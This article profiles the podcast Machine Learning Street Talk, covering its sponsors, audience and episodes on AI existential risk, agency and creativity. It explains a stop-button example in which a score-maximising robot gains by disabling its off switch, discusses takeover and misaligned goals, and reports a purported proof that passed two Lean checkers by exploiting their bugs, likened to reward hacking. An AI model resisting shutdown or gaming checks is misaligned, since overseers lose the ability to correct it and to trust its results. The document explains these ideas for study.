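The show is described on its Substack newsletter as a media production company, according to Reletter's *Machine Learning Street Talk*. The newsletter can't earn much, since it had published only three issues, all free. For a time the show was "entirely funded from Patreon donations", according to a note published with Machine Learning Street Talk's *Connor Leahy*, so the sponsorship by Weights and Biases had evidently ended. Members got access to a private Discord server, biweekly calls, early access to episodes and exclusive recordings.

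By November 2024 the show again had a sponsor, Tufa AI Labs, a Zurich research lab that used its message to recruit engineers. Sponsors in 2026 included Cyber Fund, which invited founders to apply to its start-up programme, and Parallel, which sells web search for AI agents. Companies like these buy a short message partway through an episode about something else. In three episodes from autumn 2026, the message lasted 36 to 55 seconds.

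Companies have also supported whole episodes about themselves. In May 2025 Machine Learning Street Talk put the word "SPONSORED" in the title of a 50-minute episode on Chai, a social AI platform. On 1 October 2026 Scarfe interviewed Shawn Wen, chief technology officer of PolyAI, which makes voice agents that talk to businesses' callers. The episode was produced "in partnership with PolyAI", but this was disclosed after the summary of the interview and not in the title. There is no mention of a payment in the notes, so PolyAI may have contributed in some other way.

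Wen described a new model that works directly on sound. It first predicts whose turn it is to speak, then composes a text reply with citations, and finally writes a transcript so that the business can audit the call. PolyAI trained it on real, noisy calls with artificial noise added, and found that recordings cleaned too thoroughly made it worse. Engineers can learn from such details, which usually only the company knows. Wen also explained why PolyAI built its own model and why public benchmarks are a poor guide to voice agents. He may well be right about the benchmarks, but a company that sells voice agents gains if customers distrust public comparisons, and no rival was there to disagree. The disclosure gives listeners a reason to check such claims elsewhere, but they can't tell from it whether PolyAI influenced the questions.

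Guests can have interests even when no company pays for an episode. After interviewing Carson for Machine Learning Street Talk's *When AI Decides You're a Threat* (2026), the hosts learned that the group he heads is supported by donors aligned with effective altruism, a movement that finances much of the work on AI risk. They added this to the episode notes and said that the donors hadn't sponsored the episode.

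Audience figures for the show are rough. Choppity's *Machine Learning Street Talk Podcast*, an undated page by a software vendor, lists 150,000 YouTube subscribers and ranks the show eleventh among 50 AI podcasts. Its figures for Spotify (180,000 followers) and Apple Podcasts (220,000) are estimates. Adding the three numbers would probably count many people more than once, since they may follow the show on several services. Rephonic, a podcast database, lists an average score of 4.8 out of 5 from 706 ratings.

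### Connor Leahy and the stop button

Connor Leahy has argued on the show more often than most guests that AI is an existential risk. Scarfe, Stenlake and Kilcher questioned him for two hours in Machine Learning Street Talk's *AI Alignment & AGI Fire Alarm*, released on 1 November 2020. At the time, he was a machine learning engineer at the company Aleph Alpha and a founder of EleutherAI, an open research group. Leahy described alignment as philosophy with a deadline. He thought that an intelligence explosion was near, that AI would go wrong by default, and that nobody knew what to do about it. He compared the situation to climate change, but with harder problems, less time and worse consequences.

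The argument depends mainly on two ideas discussed in the episode. According to the orthogonality thesis, a system of any level of intelligence could in principle have almost any goal, so a very capable machine need not have goals that people would approve of. Instrumental convergence is the idea that very different goals lead to the same intermediate steps, such as acquiring resources and avoiding being switched off.

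The panel spent about nine minutes on utility functions and the stop button, which show how this could happen without any malice. As an invented example, suppose that a robot earns 10 points for making tea, and that with probability p its owner will press a stop button first, leaving it with nothing. The robot's expected scores are

button left alone: 10(1 − p)

button disabled: 10

Disabling the button is therefore better whenever p is above zero, although nobody programmed the robot to value its own survival. An obvious fix is to give it s points for being stopped, which raises the first score to 10(1 − p) + sp. The robot still gains by disabling the button if s is less than 10, and it gains by pressing the button itself if s is more than 10. If s is exactly 10, it scores the same either way and has no reason to keep the button working.

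The arithmetic is sound, but it applies to a machine that maximises a fixed score and understands what the button does. Most of the later disagreement on the show is about whether training produces such machines. The 2020 panel noted that people don't have coherent utility functions.

Leahy recorded another interview with Machine Learning Street Talk in December 2022, when he was chief executive of the AI company Conjecture and ChatGPT had just become a success. He discussed the orthogonality thesis again and warned against imagining AI systems as people. He later debated the programmer George Hotz on the show. Hotz's opening statement was on intelligence and power, while Leahy opened with the technical problem of alignment and the difficulty of getting people to coordinate. According to the show's chapter list, they soon moved on to individual sovereignty and whether life is better in America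 or Somalia. The show also hosted a debate between Leahy and a leading advocate of effective accelerationism known by the pseudonym Beff Jezos. Effective accelerationism favours developing AI as fast as possible.

### Yudkowsky and Wolfram

In November 2024, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), spoke with the physicist and software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram on the show for four hours and 19 minutes. According to Machine Learning Street Talk's *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk* (2024), Yudkowsky argued that advanced AI threatens humanity's existence because alignment is so hard and because systems may develop goals that diverge from human values. MIRI (2025) reported that he dislikes the phrase "AI risk" because nobody would speak of "asteroid risk" if an asteroid were heading straight for Earth.

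The last part of his case depends on the difference between what training rewards and what the trained system pursues. Evolution is the usual example. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, but it produced people who want food, sex and company, and who use contraception. Training might likewise reward an AI for helpfulness but produce a system that pursues something else, which only coincided with helpfulness during training.

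Wolfram accepted that there were risks, but questioned whether AI systems would necessarily develop the goal-directed behaviour that Yudkowsky fears. They spent 21 minutes on whether to explain an AI by its purposes or by its mechanism. Gravity explains why a stone rolls downhill, and supposing that the stone wants to reach the valley adds nothing. Wolfram's work on computational irreducibility makes the question harder, because the only way to find out what some programs will do, including very short ones, is to run every step. If AI systems are like this, both confident forecasts of disaster and guarantees of safety look doubtful.

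Yudkowsky answers this in his writings by arguing that people can often predict where a capable system will end up without predicting how it gets there. An amateur playing a chess grandmaster can't guess the grandmaster's next move but can be fairly sure of losing. The example doesn't settle Wolfram's doubt about whether an AI would have a stable aim at all, because in chess the aim is known in advance.

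Listeners disagreed about how well the conversation worked. In *Yudkowsky + Wolfram on AI Risk* (2024), the New Savanna blogger found it too long and rambling to recommend as a whole, but better than expected. The blogger thought the two worked hard to understand each other whenever they began to talk past each other, and that by the fourth hour they had interesting things to say about computation and risk. In *Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion*, a listener on the forum LessWrong described an incredibly frustrating first hour, in which Wolfram kept raising points that Yudkowsky had answered at length in 2008. In the second hour, Wolfram began to ask how small accidental quirks in a learning algorithm might lead to unwanted behaviour later, which the listener recognised as a real problem. A commenter under that post accused Wolfram of being deliberately obtuse.

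An Apple Podcasts review on Rephonic said the moderator had wasted the time of both guests and the audience. The reviewer named nobody, but the complaint applies to Scarfe because he runs the show. The order of topics partly supports it. Personal identity, mathematical truth and quantum mechanics all came up in the first 80 minutes, while the part on goals and alignment began after two hours and 50 minutes. A firmer moderator could have reached that part sooner, but the guests might not have understood each other as well, since listeners who praised the later hours credited the effort the two had made along the way.

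### From superintelligence to the law of war

In March 2025 Leahy returned with his colleague Gabriel Alfour for Machine Learning Street Talk's *The Compendium*, named after their long document on the dangers of superintelligence. They warned of "intelligence domination", meaning that a sufficiently advanced AI could subordinate humanity much as humans dominate less intelligent species. Unlike those species, however, humans are designing the system that might dominate them, which gives them at least a chance to shape it. Leahy's case therefore still depends on the claim that AI's designers don't know how to do so.

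That June the show brought together Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and forecasts rapid progress towards superintelligence; Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; and Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of large language models who also worries about AI. The two-hour episode was called *Three Red Lines We're About to Cross Toward AGI*.

Brad Carson's concerns were more immediate. Carson served two terms in the US Congress, was the Army's General Counsel, and now heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns on AI policy. He told Duggar that calling AI unstoppable is a dangerous mistake, because people have restrained technologies before. He cited the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, and pointed out that the West still controls the chips that AI runs on.

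Duggar objected for most of the 80 minutes and raised military targeting. In the case Machine Learning Street Talk describes, software from Palantir gives a person a score of 0.73 for being a combatant, and a strike follows. If such a score is statistically accurate, 27 of every 100 people who receive it are not combatants. An army may accept that error rate in advance, and then nobody is held responsible for any particular death. A court-martial can't try a model as it would an officer, and even researchers who study the inside of neural networks can't explain why the model picked that person.

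Asilomar is a weaker precedent than Carson wanted. Scientists had already paused some of the experiments in 1974, and the conference let most of them resume under safety rules, so Asilomar is a better example of regulation than of a halt. It also involved a small community with little money at stake. Chips are a more promising comparison, because a few companies make the most advanced ones and governments can control their export.

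### Scarfe on goals and agency

Scarfe gave his own view of AI existential risk in *Agentialism and the Free Energy Principle*, an essay from around the end of 2023 that appears on Reletter's list of the show's newsletters. It draws on the neuroscientist Karl Friston, who holds that anything that keeps itself distinct from its surroundings behaves as if it were predicting them and trying to avoid surprises. Scarfe stressed the "as if". A thermostat can usefully be described as wanting the room at 20 degrees, but it doesn't actually want anything. Scarfe suspected that goals in general are useful fictions that people use to explain behaviour. He also wrote that language models have no agency of their own and depend on the people who use them.

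He objected in particular to the orthogonality thesis. He thought goals and intelligence both arise from a system's physical workings and are probably entangled in very complicated ways, so engineers couldn't combine any goal with any level of intelligence. Friston discussed the subject soon afterwards in Machine Learning Street Talk's *DOES AI HAVE AGENCY?* (2024), whose notes extend agency beyond human decisions to how all living systems deal with their environment.

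Calling goals a fiction does little to reduce the risk. A program that acts to stay switched on is just as hard to switch off, whether or not it really wants to stay on. The claim that goals and intelligence are entangled is a stronger argument, because it would rule out some of the combinations that Leahy and Yudkowsky worry about. But Scarfe would need to show that it rules out the dangerous ones, since evolution entangled goals and intelligence in humans and some people are still both clever and cruel.

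Scarfe returned to agency two years later in an essay with Jeremy Budd, a mathematician at the University of Birmingham who had joined the show's Discord server. In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated*, Budd and Scarfe (2026) wrote that agency requires intelligence, but that an intelligent system need not have agency. They saw no reason why a machine with knowledge and the capacity to reason must also have "future-pointing control". This is slightly at odds with the earlier essay, in which goals and intelligence were hard to separate. If the later view is right, people could build intelligent systems that pursue no goals, which would be reassuring. Companies still choose to build agents, however, because customers want tasks done.

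### Scarfe on understanding and creativity

Most of the 2026 essay is about why current AI, in the opinion of its two authors, lacks creativity. They start from the standard definition, by which a creative work is original and also effective or valuable, and connect it with a formal definition of open-endedness by Tim Rocktäschel's team at Google DeepMind. Imagine an observer who sees a system's products one after another and tries to predict the later ones. Let L(t, T) be the observer's average error in predicting product T after seeing the first t. The system is open-ended if

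- for any fixed t, L(t, T) keeps reaching higher values as T moves further into the future (the products are novel);
- for any fixed T, L(t, T) falls as t grows (the products are learnable).

A tune that repeats forever fails the novelty requirement. Random digits are not learnable, because seeing more of them makes the next one no easier to guess. Scarfe told Rocktäschel in an interview that he had read the requirement for both novelty and learnability as a definition of creativity.

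Budd and Scarfe think that it is also necessary to understand how an idea came about. They had started from completely different positions and changed their account in August 2025, after reading a paper by Akarsh Kumar, Jeff Clune, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley. Until then Scarfe had relied heavily on Stanley's argument for exploring without fixed objectives. The paper compared networks that draw the same picture but were produced in different ways. In a network that people had evolved step by step by choosing images they found interesting, a single adjustment could open and close the mouth of a skull. In a network that gradient descent had trained to copy the finished image, similar adjustments distorted the whole picture. Kumar and his colleagues call the second network's knowledge fractured, because it stores one idea in several unconnected pieces, and entangled, because changing one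 feature disturbs others.

From this, Budd and Scarfe concluded that existing AI systems can often recognise a good solution but produce mediocre ones when asked to generate them from scratch. Engineers have improved the results by adding outside constraints, such as programs that check the answers, but in their view the understanding then comes from those constraints and not from the AI. Scarfe had gone further when he introduced the earlier essay on LinkedIn. He called it "preposterous" to think that a language model combined with a search for a predefined goal would create new knowledge, since it would only recombine existing knowledge.

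### The test of mathematics

Results in mathematics have gone against the prediction about search. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which features in the Hartnett documentary, combines a language model with a search for proofs in Lean, and solved olympiad problems at silver-medal standard. Those problems had known answers, but AI has also solved open ones. An OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about the unit distance problem, which is among the references for Scarfe's interview with Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura. The problem is to find the largest number of pairs among n points on a flat surface that can be exactly one unit apart. For four points the answer is five, given by two equilateral triangles that share a side, but for large n it is very hard to find. AI has settled many other open problems in 2026, some of them much more famous.

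These results are original, and a correct proof is valuable to mathematicians, so they meet the standard definition of creativity. They are also hard to call mediocre. Scarfe could instead appeal to a distinction by Margaret Boden, a pioneer of research on computational creativity, between exploring an existing set of rules and transforming the rules. Most proofs explore existing rules, but so does most of what human mathematicians publish.

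He could also point out that people chose many of the problems. The psychologist Mark Runco similarly argues that machines show only "pseudo-creativity" because they lack intent and their own motivation. But Budd and Scarfe had already answered Runco with an example from the physicist Richard Feynman. An aeroplane doesn't fly the way an albatross does, yet nobody calls that pseudo-flight. They said they had nothing against unfamiliar processes and objected to the AI of the time only because it demonstrably failed: it was easily fooled, poor at transferring what it had learned, and derivative. AI is no longer derivative in mathematics.

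Their point about outside constraints has lasted better, and a practical example came up when Scarfe interviewed de Moura on 30 September 2026. Lean accepts a proof only if a small program called the kernel approves every step, and cautious users also run a second, independently written checker. De Moura described how both had accepted a purported proof of the Collatz conjecture, which says that every positive whole number eventually leads to 1 if one repeatedly halves even numbers, and triples odd ones and adds one. According to Machine Learning Street Talk, the proof had apparently exploited a different bug in each checker. Two checkers that each let through one faulty proof in 1,000 at random should both fail together only once in a million, but that calculation doesn't apply when the proof comes from a search for whatever the checkers will accept. The panel had discussed the same problem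 with Leahy in 2020 when they talked about faulty reward functions, since a system rewarded for passing a test may find a way to pass without doing what the test was for.
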